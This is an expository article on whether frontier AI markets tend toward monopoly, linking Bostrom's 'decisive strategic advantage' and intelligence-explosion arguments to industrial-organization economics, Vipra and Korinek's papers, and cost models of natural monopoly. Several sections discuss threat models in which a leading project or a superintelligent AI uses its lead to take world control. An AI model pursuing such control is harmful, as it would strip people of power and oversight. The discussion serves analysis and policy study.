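# Industrial-organization economics and winner-take-all accounts of frontier AI

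## Decisive strategic advantage and market power

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) safety and economists who study competition both examine the possibility that one AI developer will leave all the others behind. The safety writers use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. The economists use "market power" for a seller's ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing its customers. Both groups now apply their terms to the few companies that build frontier models, which are the most capable foundation models at a given time. Foundation models are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots.

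Around 2022, economists and antitrust lawyers began to ask whether the market for frontier models would be winner-take-all, with one participant ending up with nearly everything. This concern rests on different arguments from the older safety worry about decisive strategic advantage, despite their similarity, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the other.

### How a lead might become control

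The safety worry goes back at least to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

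In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked how an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described would affect the balance of power between the projects building the machines. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The argument that some project might get one is that it could take the lead, extend that lead faster than rivals can copy its advances, and then use it to gain control.

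A head start of a few months or years would not be unusual. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the great powers raced to develop in the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb, satellite launch and the intercontinental missile. The gap between the first country and the second ranged from about one month for human spaceflight to about sixty months for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads.

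The growth of the lead is the contentious part. Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, O is the "optimization power" applied to improving it (roughly, effort weighted by skill), and R is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. At first people supply most of O, but after what Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it. If R stays at a constant k, and the system's contribution equals its intelligence, the equation becomes dI/dt = I/k. The solution is exponential growth, I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting level of intelligence.

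An example from Bostrom's book shows how the speed of the transition could affect a race. Suppose a project needs a year to go from human-level AI to something far beyond it, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to finish. A project that starts six months ahead of its nearest rival finishes in month twelve, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. A six-month lead would hardly matter if the same transition took thirty years, and Bostrom accepted that several projects would probably complete a decades-long transition at about the same time.

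Followers can narrow a leader's advantage by imitating its ideas, and Bostrom added that a frontrunner might face expropriation, taxation or a break-up under anti-monopoly law. But a follower that has fallen too far behind may be unable to use what it learns, and a leader that is far enough ahead could stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. An AI system running its own development would also have no disgruntled employees for a rival to poach.

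An actor with an overwhelming lead may not use it to take control. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to impose a world government. According to Bostrom, human organisations hold back because they dislike large gambles, they accept moral limits, conspirators fear one another, and conquest is ruinously expensive. He doubted that these reasons would restrain a superintelligent AI as much. He called the possible end state a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which could in principle be a democracy or a tyranny.

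The AI researcher Paul Christiano soon objected, in a reply included in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group. He argued that new technologies usually spread. A small group with an invention still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it normally sells or leases the invention because a technology is worth more the more widely people use it. A team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That would make it equal to a $10 trillion economy, which Christiano conceded in the discussion below the post is still a modest fraction of world output.

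One commenter answered that a project need not outproduce the world if it can gain control of a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize the assets of an economically dominant firm than the firm was to seize theirs. Both sides are speculating, but the exchange shows that they disagree about whether the leading project would keep its technology to itself, as in Bostrom's account, or go into business, as in Christiano's.

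AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that one project could gain such an advantage even if progress is gradual, but it also raises a related objection. If one project's AI speeds up its research, everyone else's presumably does too, so it is unclear why a single project would out-innovate all the others combined. The Industrial Revolution lends some support to this objection. It concentrated enormous power in a few leading nations, but there were always at least a few, and they kept each other in check. Whether one project can pull ahead therefore depends largely on whether its knowledge grows faster than it leaks, and on what the project gains by selling access to that knowledge. Economists have long studied both questions in other industries.

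### The economists' vocabulary

Industrial organization is the branch of economics that studies how firms behave and why "certain industries are organized as they are", as the online economics library Econlib puts it. Its best-known living practitioner is probably the French economist Jean Tirole. When he won the economics prize in 2014, the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* credited him above all with clarifying how to understand and regulate industries with a few powerful firms.

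Economists usually judge market power against perfect competition, in which no firm can set its price. A wheat farmer who asks a few cents more than the going rate sells nothing. A drug company with a patent on the only treatment for a disease has market power, because it can charge many times what the pills cost to make and patients will still buy them.

Market power lasts only if obstacles, which economists call barriers to entry, keep other sellers out. A city that caps the number of taxi licences creates one. The definition is disputed beyond clear cases like this. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on competition policy, notes that some scholars don't count an obstacle as a barrier if the established firms also faced it when they entered. On this narrower definition, the cost of computing is not a barrier to entry in AI, no matter how few newcomers can afford it, because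 today's leading developers all had to pay for enormous amounts of computing before they had much to sell.

Costs can limit the number of firms in an industry even without any such obstacle. A newspaper pays its reporters the same whether it prints one copy or a hundred thousand, so the average cost of a copy falls as the print run grows, which is an economy of scale. An economy of scope arises when one firm can make two things more cheaply than two separate firms could, as when an airline carries freight beneath its passengers. Where such savings are strong enough, the result is a natural monopoly, which Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Monopoly and Market Power* describes as an industry that a single firm can serve at lower cost than several. The water mains under a street are the standard example, since a second set of pipes would double the digging without supplying more water. Economists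 also have a formal test based on total cost. Because the concept concerns only costs, a natural monopolist may still be poorly run, charge too much and use outdated technology.

Network effects make a product more valuable to each customer as others join. The first telephone was useless, and each new subscriber made everyone else's more valuable. A network with many users attracts more, and a rival with a better product may still fail because nobody is on it. The effect seems fairly weak for AI models. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic analysis of the market for foundation models, Korinek and Vipra (2024) observe that a ChatGPT user gains little directly when other people join.

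Finally, contestability can undo much of the above. A market is contestable when outsiders can enter quickly and leave again without losing their investment. If one airline served a route but others could move planes onto it next week, and move them off again when fares fell, that airline would have to keep its fares low despite having every passenger. Korinek and Vipra call the market for frontier AI contestable for anyone willing to spend enough, and they cite xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had a model among the top three within 17 months of its founding. This is good evidence that entry was possible, but weaker evidence of contestability in the strict sense, because an airline can move its planes to another route, while a developer cannot recover the money it spent training a disappointing model.

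### Large shares, thin margins

The air route also shows why a large market share does not by itself prove market power. Market share measures past sales, while market power depends on what customers would do if the seller raised its price and which other firms are ready to serve them.

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's products took 39 percent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, took another 30 percent, according to figures that Korinek and Vipra reproduce. Google had 7 percent. The combined OpenAI and Microsoft share of 69 percent would raise competition concerns, but by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had produced models better than OpenAI's original GPT-4, which had led the field. On a public leaderboard where users compare two answers and pick the better one, OpenAI's best model had about a 55 percent chance of beating Google's. OpenAI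 had meanwhile cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than twenty months.

The price cut alone is weaker evidence of competition than margins are, since a monopolist whose costs collapse will usually lower its prices too. Many observers thought that the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which is why Korinek and Vipra liken the situation to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of one more unit. The figures for share of spending also left out an important competitor, Meta's Llama models, which any customer could turn to but which earned no revenue because Meta gave them away.

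A price war does not guarantee cheap AI in the long run. The big digital platforms of the early 2000s also went through years of rivalry and losses, until a shake-out left one or a few survivors that could charge what they liked. Economists call that shift market tipping. A price war can be expected in the early years of a market that is about to tip, as well as in a healthy one. The antitrust scholars Maurice Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi report that many competition officials have admitted to missing the shift last time, and they conclude in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that keeping a market contestable is far easier than making it contestable again.

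### Who sells what

"The AI market" is several markets stacked in layers. The table shows these layers and some of the prominent firms in each as of 2024, drawing on Stucke and Ezrachi and on Korinek and Vipra.

| Layer | What it supplies | Prominent firms, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | Nvidia; Google, with chips of its own design |
| Cloud computing | Rented processors in large data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google |
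| Models | Foundation models, sold as a service or free to download | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral |
| Applications | Products built on models, such as chatbots and office software | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google |
| Distribution | Phones and other channels through which people reach applications | Apple, Google |

Competition can be fierce in one layer and nearly absent in the next. While the model developers were undercutting one another, Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, according to a Wells Fargo estimate cited by Korinek and Vipra. In the competitive ideal that Stucke and Ezrachi describe, every layer would have several rivals and no firm would operate in more than one layer, but Google appears in all five rows. So "winning" in AI could mean having the best model or owning something that every model developer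 has to buy.

At the model layer, the leaderboard's top four in November 2024 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, in that order. In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail these by some months. The three companies therefore share a lead of about the size Bostrom found in several of the historical technology races.

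### From one market to everything

Decisive strategic advantage and market dominance can occur separately. A secret project with no customers could in theory gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a company could supply every AI model in the world without dominating anything else. In her notes on Bostrom's chapter, Grace pointed out that all the copies of one AI system could together outperform the rest of humanity without forming a strategic unit, because different parties might control them. Ordinary monopolists are also subject to governments. Standard Oil refined most of America's oil, but the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911.

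Decisive strategic advantage and market power have some causes in common. Three years after his book, Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have a temporary monopoly even without legal protection. He also reasoned that if developers keep everything secret, each must make all the discoveries itself, so a group's chance of winning the race rises more than in proportion to its size. This economy of scale in research favours large firms whether they are competing for revenue or for a decisive strategic advantage.

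Korinek and Vipra take the connection furthest. They suggest that a laboratory with better models may use them to build the next ones faster than its rivals can, and so steadily extend its lead. If AI could eventually do any cognitive work that people do, the market for foundation models would be the entire economy, and whoever controlled it would hold power far beyond business. In this scenario, which they rightly call speculative, the economists' worry about market power becomes Bostrom's worry about a decisive strategic advantage. A 69 percent share of a market then worth about $3 billion a year is far from that kind of control, and it is unclear at what point between the two winning a market becomes evidence that a firm could gain such an advantage.

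## How the worry entered competition economics

By 2018, researchers who worried about superintelligent AI were already borrowing terms from industrial organization. The main one was Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led the Centre for the Governance of AI, then a small research group at Oxford. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he traced the group to the university's Future of Humanity Institute, whose best-known work on the subject was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Five years later, two researchers with ties to the same centre wrote a detailed economic study of the market for foundation models. They revised it twice in fourteen months, and the revisions show which parts of their argument depended on the state of the market.

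### Oligopoly on a list of dangers

In slides for a talk at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, Dafoe listed "AI Oligopolies", markets with a few dominant sellers, among the extreme challenges that near-term AI could bring. He reasoned that AI industries might be natural global monopolies because their marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, is close to zero. This argument omits a necessary premise, that the first unit is expensive to produce. Copying a recipe also costs nothing, yet thousands of people publish recipes because writing one is cheap too.

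The idea soon became a regular item on Dafoe's lists of AI risks. In *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), a talk at Stanford, he named "an oligopolistic global market structure" alongside mass unemployment, extreme inequality and reinforced authoritarianism. The abstract of his research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), published that August, uses the same phrase and also lists an AI race that sacrifices safety.

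Market structure was still a minor theme. The agenda's introduction does not include oligopoly among its four sources of catastrophic risk, which are lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, AI systems that do not share human values, and the erosion of values through competition. The fourth risk comes from competition itself, which economists usually see as the cure for a dominant firm. People who must keep choosing between what they care about and what keeps them competitive may gradually give up what they care about.

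Dafoe also treated markets and races between developers as separate topics. Slides by Dafoe (2019) put "natural global oligopolies" under international political economy, next to tax law, while the agenda discusses races under international security. He had identified both topics of the later debate, but he had not yet used a firm's growing market share to help explain how it might come to dominate the world.

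### Cheap computing and scarce experts

Economists were approaching AI from the customer's side. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, wrote a chapter for a volume that came out of a September 2017 conference in Toronto on the economics of AI. His chapter, *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (Varian 2019), examines how machine learning might change both the firms that supply AI and the industries that adopt it.

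Varian found few obstacles for a company that wanted to start. Machine learning of that period needed labelled examples, algorithms and computing power. Universities and technology companies gave away examples and algorithms, and cloud providers rented out computers cheaply. Those providers also sold ready-made services, such as image recognition for a tenth of a cent or less per image, and he called the competition among them intense. The main bottleneck was a shortage of people with the right skills, and he expected universities to train more of them.

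Varian also doubted that the firm with the most data would keep winning. He pointed to a Stanford collection of 20,580 photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. A program trained on it to identify breeds became more accurate with more photographs, but each addition helped less than the one before. In ImageNet, a yearly image-recognition contest, the error rate fell for several years while the number of training images stayed the same, so the gains must have come from better algorithms, hardware and expertise.

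His most important point for the later debate was that companies could now rent time in someone else's data centre instead of buying their own. This turned a fixed cost, which a firm pays however much it sells, into a variable one. That is true for a shop that pays by the image, but much less true for a company that trains a frontier model, which must pay for training before it has any customers and pays the same amount however many it gets. Even on rented computers, training is a fixed cost in the sense that matters for economies of scale. This distinction hardly mattered to most businesses in 2017, but it became central once a single training run cost a hundred million dollars.

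Varian asked whether late adopters can imitate early ones and whether early success brings a large competitive advantage. These are Bostrom's questions about leaders and followers, applied to business. But Varian asked them about firms that use machine learning, such as retailers, and better sales forecasts do not make a retailer better at building AI.

### Shared institutions and few shared citations

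Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek brought these lines of thought together in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), which they first published at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Vipra was then a fellow of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Korinek, an economics professor at the University of Virginia, led the centre's work on the economics of AI.

Their references suggest a looser connection with the older literature than their affiliations do. Neither the first version nor the last cites Bostrom, Dafoe, Varian or the American law professor Tejas Narechania, who had already argued that machine learning could be a natural monopoly. They do cite other work on AI safety. The 2023 references include a paper on regulating frontier AI that Korinek co-wrote, and the last version refers to Good's 1965 article. So they did not come to the subject independently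 of the safety community, although they based their case on costs and barriers to entry rather than on Bostrom's text.

Competition officials had a different reason to be interested. Korinek and Vipra recount that critics accused regulators of acting too late when Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook became dominant, and that regulators did not want to repeat the mistake. The US Federal Trade Commission published its concerns about generative AI in June 2023, Britain's competition authority followed in September, and American, British and EU authorities issued a joint statement in July 2024. Worrying about another Google does not require believing in an intelligence explosion. Stucke and Ezrachi's warning about missed tipping draws on the same experience with platforms. Competition scholars therefore probably reached AI by at least two routes, and the Vipra and Korinek drafts document only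 one.

The vocabularies have continued to mix. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, calls competition policy "a critical tool" in the abstract of a more recent paper and lists "existential risk" among the paper's keywords.

### Three versions of one paper

The table compares the three versions of Vipra and Korinek's study.

| Version | Leading models | Expected market for the best models | Treatment of self-improvement |
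|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | GPT-4 ahead, Google close behind | A tendency towards natural monopoly | One paragraph |
| April 2024 | OpenAI and Google level, others well behind | A tendency towards concentration | A footnote |
| November 2024 | Four laboratories close together, many others near | Fierce competition now, possible concentration later | A named mechanism in the main text |

In 2023, Vipra and Korinek based their argument mainly on economies of scale, which arise because training a model is expensive and running it is comparatively cheap. They expected one firm or a few to supply the best models, with much stronger competition among suppliers of less capable ones. They added in a footnote that a single producer would in principle be the most efficient arrangement, because rivals waste resources training several large models for the same tasks. The drawback is the market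 power that the single producer would gain.

Vipra and Korinek were answering a memo by a Google engineer that leaked in May 2023. The engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting defence against competitors, because outsiders could build small, cheap models that came close to the large ones. His examples included Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made by training a small Meta model on ChatGPT's answers. Vipra and Korinek cited later research that found such imitations did well on general questions but lacked the breadth and depth of the models they copied.

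Korinek and Vipra presented the next version of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* to a panel of economists in Brussels in April 2024. By then Google had caught up with OpenAI. On MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem-solving in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 90.1 and Google's Gemini Ultra 90.0. The next-best model, from the French company Mistral, scored 81.2. The new abstract no longer mentioned natural monopoly, and the paper already described price competition between the two leaders as fierce.

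The 69 percent share held by OpenAI and Microsoft first appears in this April draft, so it played no part in the first version's conclusion. It is a share of spending in 2023, whereas the first version measured market shares by visits to chatbot websites in July of that year. The November paper, which described fierce competition, repeated the 69 percent figure unchanged, so a fall in OpenAI's measured share cannot explain the change in conclusion.

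The quality of rival models can. For the November version, Korinek and Vipra relied on LMSYS, the public leaderboard of user votes, which converts the votes into scores like those of chess players. If model A's score exceeds model B's by Δ points, the probability that a user prefers A's answer is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

OpenAI's best model had 1,340 points, and the best model from Anthropic, the fourth-placed laboratory, had 1,286. The 54-point gap gives OpenAI's model about a 58 percent chance of winning a comparison between the two. The original GPT-4, released eighteen months before OpenAI's new model, had 1,186 points, so the new model would beat it about 71 percent of the time. At that pace of 154 points in eighteen months, Anthropic was roughly six months behind OpenAI, though this is a crude estimate because scores need not rise steadily.

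The switch from a knowledge test to a ranking based on user preferences could have made the models look more alike than they were, since two systems may write equally pleasant replies to everyday requests and still differ greatly on hard problems. However, MMLU scores had reportedly bunched together too, so the new measure is unlikely to explain the whole change.

The first version predicted in 2023 that computing costs would not deter entry for long at the level of performance models had then reached, and that the serious barrier would be in building larger and more capable models. The sixteen laboratories that overtook the original GPT-4 roughly fit that prediction. The surprise was that four companies were so close together at the new frontier, where the first version had predicted entry would be hardest.

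The November paper kept the cost argument but now treated natural monopoly as one of several forces instead of the likely outcome. Spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled each year, and the paper warned that a market of a given size could support ever fewer developers. If margins stay the same, revenue must also triple each year to pay for the same number of competitors. The paper suggested that developers had begun to notice, and cited Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up, in a deal that included $650 million for a licence. But the market was also expected to grow, and the paper left open whether costs or revenue would rise faster.

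The cost estimates had also fallen. The April estimate for Google's Gemini was about $630 million, with three quarters of it, or some $470 million, for computing. The November estimate for the computing behind Gemini Ultra was $130 million. Both figures came from Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Such a large revision is a reason for caution about any forecast of how many firms can afford to compete.

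### The intelligence explosion moves into the main text

Vipra and Korinek gave self-improvement a larger role as competition increased. In 2023 they discussed it in connection with first-mover advantages, which they thought depended partly on the pace of technological change. They reasoned that if models could improve themselves, change would be rapid and sustained, and incumbents would keep their lead only if they invested even more in research, production, distribution and marketing.

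By April 2024 Korinek and Vipra saw the effect differently. They wrote in a footnote that a model able to improve itself without human help would cause the leader's advantages to snowball and "create a large monopoly". They added that a non-profit in this position might use it to benefit society. OpenAI was notionally owned by a non-profit, but they said this did not settle what would guide the company's behaviour.

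In November, Korinek and Vipra called the idea the intelligence feedback loop and dropped the requirement that a model work alone, since better tools for a laboratory's human researchers are enough to sustain the loop. Good's intelligence explosion becomes the extreme case, in which humans no longer take part in the research. The loop lets the leader pull further ahead only if the difficulty of making new progress does not rise too fast. Bostrom called this difficulty recalcitrance.

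Their evidence for the loop was thin. They noted that AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code. This shows that a leading developer uses AI in its own work, but its rivals can do the same, and a feedback loop that speeds everyone up equally gives the leader no added advantage. Google was also not first on the leaderboard at the time.

The change of emphasis still makes sense. Neither high fixed costs nor OpenAI's early start had yet left one firm alone at the frontier, which weakened the claim about current market structure. An argument about what future models might do does not depend on how firms rank today, so it could hold despite that evidence.

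The November warning that concentration could lead to an "unprecedented accumulation of power" also depends on a forecast of capabilities, since it applies to a future in which AI can perform any cognitive task that people can. By contrast, the paper notes, the economist Daron Acemoglu had estimated that generative AI would add only 0.07 percent a year to growth over the next decade, in which case concentration in AI would be a footnote in economic history. The paper says that market concentration would probably turn into social and political power but does not explain how. Bostrom at least discussed what a leader might do with its advantage and what might hold it back.

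### Matching the two arguments

Each step of Bostrom's argument can be paired with its nearest equivalent in economics and with something an outsider could in principle observe.

| Strategic argument | Economic counterpart | Observable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One project takes the lead | A gap in quality between products | Ratings of competing models; months until a rival catches up |
| Followers fail to copy its advances | Barriers to entry | How many developers pass an earlier frontier model, and what they spend |
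| Its AI speeds up its own improvement | Increasing returns, through the intelligence feedback loop | Whether the gap widens as developers use AI for research |
| It keeps its best technology to itself | Foreclosure, which shuts rivals out of something they need | Delays between internal use and release; who gets early access |
| It uses its advantage to take control | None | Abilities in areas such as cyber-operations and military strategy |

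The matches are loose, even in the first four rows. Many people keep using the chatbot they know, which makes it harder for a rival company to win customers but doesn't stop its researchers from building a better model. Secrecy can protect a lead in either customers or model quality. OpenAI withheld the size and design of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety.

Self-improvement is only one form of increasing returns. In the November version, Korinek and Vipra list four others that helped digital platforms become dominant: economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback loops, and users' reluctance to switch. Most of these make a product cheaper or more attractive without making its developer better at research, but they can still contribute indirectly to a strategic lead. Vipra and Korinek pointed out in 2023 that a firm with monopoly profits has more money to develop the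 next, more powerful model, and may be able to corner the supply of chips and skilled people.

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave early access to a few companies, including the language-learning app Duolingo, the payments company Stripe and the bank Morgan Stanley. Economists worry that such customers gain an edge over competitors that lack access, a form of what they call foreclosure. A project seeking a decisive strategic advantage might go further and give nobody access, even though it would lose the revenue.

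The last row of the table is empty in the middle because taking control does not require a market. In his 2018 agenda, for example, Dafoe imagined a leading laboratory that expects, with a big push, to reach superhuman ability within 6 to 24 months in strategic areas including cyber-operations, intelligence analysis, persuasion and AI research. The scenario does not depend on customers. A government could hold such capabilities, and so could a laboratory that sells nothing, if somebody paid for its computers.

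Such a project would have a market share of zero, and no prices or margins for an economist to examine. If a defence ministry trained its own model on its own computers, a competition authority would have no merger to review and no customers to protect. The intelligence feedback loop can also run on unreleased models, so a commercial laboratory could extend its research lead before its sales changed. Chip purchases, electricity use and the movement of researchers would be better clues.

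## Natural monopoly: the cost theory and the cost data

Economists who expect frontier AI to end with one seller usually begin with costs. A developer trains a model once and can then run it for any number of customers, so a second developer that trains a similar model seems to pay for the same work again. Economists have an exact test for whether this makes an industry a natural monopoly, but an industry can pass the test and still support several sellers. The number that survive depends on how the training cost compares with what customers spend, and on how hard the sellers compete.

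### The test

Let C(q) be the lowest total cost at which one firm can supply a quantity q. The industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can always supply the whole quantity for less than two firms that divide it between them:

C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2).

Economists call a cost function with this property subadditive. The economist William Baumol set out the test in a 1977 paper on industries with more than one product.

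In the simplest description, a model developer pays a fixed training cost F plus a constant cost c per query, so its total cost is C(q) = F + cq. Two firms together spend 2F + c(q1 + q2), while a single firm serving the same queries spends F + c(q1 + q2). The single firm saves F, however the two would have divided the queries. A developer with these costs passes the test for any training cost above zero, even one dollar, so passing does not establish that the saving is large enough to matter.

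Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, explain why high fixed costs do not always produce a natural monopoly. Suppose one factory could make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be a waste, and if someone built it anyway, the two owners would undercut each other until neither could recover the cost of building. But once demand outgrows the first factory, a newcomer may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the original owner could. They add that airlines and power plants also have high fixed costs and looked like natural monopolies, but turned out not to be.

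A ping-pong company that outgrows its factory has to build another, but a developer that outgrows its data centre can copy its trained model to a second one for almost nothing. The developer needs more chips to run the model, but it does not have to pay F again.

An industry with fixed costs can still fail the test for natural monopoly if each extra query costs a firm more as its volume grows. Suppose a firm's cost of serving q queries is C(q) = F + cq + dq²/2, where F is the fixed cost, c is the initial running cost per query, and d measures how quickly the cost of an extra query rises with volume. Splitting q queries equally between two firms saves dq²/4 in running costs but adds a second F, so two firms are cheaper than one when q is greater than 2√(F/d).

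Whether a second firm would help depends on why costs rise. If a firm runs short of electricity at its sites or becomes too large to manage well, a second firm would ease the problem. It would not ease a worldwide chip shortage, because two developers would be bidding for the same chips as one.

If each query is expensive but the cost per query stays constant, costs remain subadditive, and the saving from having one firm instead of two is a smaller share of total cost. Goldstein and Salib suggest that training a model like GPT-5 costs about $1 billion and running it for ChatGPT's users costs perhaps $5 billion. On these figures, one firm would spend $6 billion, while two firms sharing the same customers would spend $7 billion in total, or 17 percent more. If training cost roughly $100 million, as it did for GPT-4, the second firm would add only 2 percent.

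### The case that AI passes

A few months before ChatGPT appeared, Tejas Narechania's *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) applied the test to machine learning. It argued that some applications may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computing costs are especially high and network effects are strong. Training is expensive and answering a query is cheap, so the average computing cost of a query falls as volume grows. Narechania concluded from this that such applications "seem computationally subadditive". The inference is sound for a single product. If average cost falls with output, splitting the same output between two firms gives each a higher average cost than one firm would have, so the total cost is higher.

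Narechania also qualified this argument, noting that software costs little to write compared with building a power plant and an electric grid, so duplicating a program wastes less than duplicating a grid, even where the program counts as a natural monopoly. The comparison has since become less reassuring, because a billion-dollar training run is closer in cost to a power plant than to an ordinary program.

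Narechania and the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman later extended the argument to chips and cloud computing in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which collects estimates of hardware costs for training and inference. Meta trained one of its early Llama models on about $25 million worth of Nvidia chips. Microsoft might have needed more than 20,000 eight-chip servers to offer ChatGPT to everyone who used Bing. At $200,000 a server, that is $4 billion, or 160 times the value of Meta's chips. For Google, which handles far more searches, one estimate reached $80 billion. The chips last for years and can do other work, so these sums are not the cost of a single model, but they suggest that inference can be a major expense even when each query is cheap.

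*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, classified data, research and the computers used for training as fixed costs and inference as a less significant variable cost, partly because training takes so much longer. Training does take much longer than producing one answer, but the relevant comparison is between one training run and all the answers the model gives before its developer replaces it.

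The RAND report's criteria are more useful. They include economies of scale and scope, network effects, sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market, and the social costs of monopoly, such as high prices and little innovation. Another criterion is that the products must be alike, because the subadditivity test compares two ways of supplying the same thing. Two models are not duplicates if one writes better code and the other is more pleasant to talk to, and Goldstein and Salib expect some customers to keep paying for both.

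Korinek and Vipra add a cost between training and inference. Developers pre-train a general model, then fine-tune it for particular uses, each at a much smaller fixed cost, and then pay to run it. One pre-trained model can copyedit, plan holidays, check code and give health advice. If F is the cost of pre-training and f the cost of one adaptation, ten specialist developers, each with its own model, would spend 10F + 10f, while a single developer serving all ten uses would spend F + 10f. These economies of scope increase the saving from having one producer. But they also let each rival spread F across customers in ten markets, which makes it easier for more than one developer to survive.

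Korinek and Vipra's figures from 2024 also allow a comparison between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and observers thought this was close to the cost of producing them. Training Google's Gemini Ultra took an estimated $130 million of computing. At OpenAI's rate, the same money would buy 13 trillion tokens, or about 14,000 tokens (some 10,000 words) for each of ChatGPT's 900 million users.

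### How many firms can afford to train

Economists cannot predict the number of sellers from a cost function alone. They also need an assumption about how firms compete. In a model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, each firm decides how much to sell, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the firms' combined quantity.

Suppose that customers spend a fixed sum S each year on AI, whatever the price, and that n identical firms supply it at a cost of c per unit. A firm that sells q out of a total Q earns

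Sq/Q − cq

before it pays for training. If each firm picks the q that maximises this sum, given what the others sell, the price comes to cn/(n − 1). With two or more firms, the share of the price left over after running costs is then 1/n. Each firm takes S/n in revenue and keeps 1/n of it, so it earns S/n². It can stay in business only if this covers F, and the number of survivors is therefore the largest whole number that does not exceed √(S/F).

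If S were $50 billion and F were $5 billion a year, three firms would earn about $5.6 billion each and could pay for training. A fourth would reduce each firm's earnings to $3.1 billion, so it would stay out. If S then doubled and F tripled, three firms would earn $11.1 billion each, less than the $15 billion cost of training, and one would have to leave. The table includes two other ways the market could grow.

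| Change | Customers' spending (S) | Training cost (F) | √(S/F) | Surviving firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 billion | $5 billion | 3.2 | 3 |
| S doubles, F stays the same | $100 billion | $5 billion | 4.5 | 4 |
| S and F both double | $100 billion | $10 billion | 3.2 | 3 |
| S doubles, F triples | $100 billion | $15 billion | 2.6 | 2 |

Every row describes a natural monopoly in the technical sense. At the starting point, three firms spend a total of $15 billion a year on training when one could spend $5 billion, and customers indirectly pay the extra $10 billion to have a choice. In return, they get lower prices. The price is one and a half times the running cost with three sellers and double the running cost with two, while a single seller could charge almost anything if customers spend S regardless of price.

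The result is different under Bertrand competition, where firms sell identical products and compete only on price. If a second firm enters, the price falls to c and neither firm recovers any of F, so a firm that foresees this will not enter. The market therefore has only one firm, even if F is tiny compared with S. Real developers are somewhere between these cases, since their models are similar but not identical.

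*Economic Foundations*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, gives the textbook view that natural monopolies are more likely in small markets and that growing demand can end them. The second row of the table is consistent with this view, but it holds F constant while the market doubles.

The economist John Sutton explained why F might not. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), he distinguished sunk costs that technology dictates, such as the price of a factory, from those that firms choose, such as advertising. A larger market makes it worth spending more to win customers, so the chosen costs can grow with the market and leave no room for newcomers. Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries across six countries. Large markets could support many producers in industries that hardly advertised, such as salt and sugar, but a few firms dominated even the largest markets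 in heavily advertised industries, such as frozen food and breakfast cereals.

Developers largely choose how much to spend on training frontier models, and nothing requires this year's best model to cost $5 billion. They can choose with some confidence because scaling laws let them predict how much a model's performance will improve with more computing. If each developer always spends a tenth of what all customers pay, S/F stays at ten and the number of firms stays at three, however large the market becomes. Sutton's mechanism requires customers who will switch sellers for a better product, which is far more plausible for some uses of AI than for others.

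### The price of a training run

Korinek and Vipra report that the computing used to train frontier models grew about 4.1-fold a year over fifteen years, while spending on it grew only about 3.1-fold because chips became cheaper. They say simple extrapolation might lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, but their own figures imply a slightly later date. Starting from Gemini Ultra's $130 million in 2023, spending would reach about $350 billion in 2030 and pass a trillion near the end of 2031. They add that no sector can outgrow the economy forever, so this growth has to stop, though it could first eliminate several competitors.

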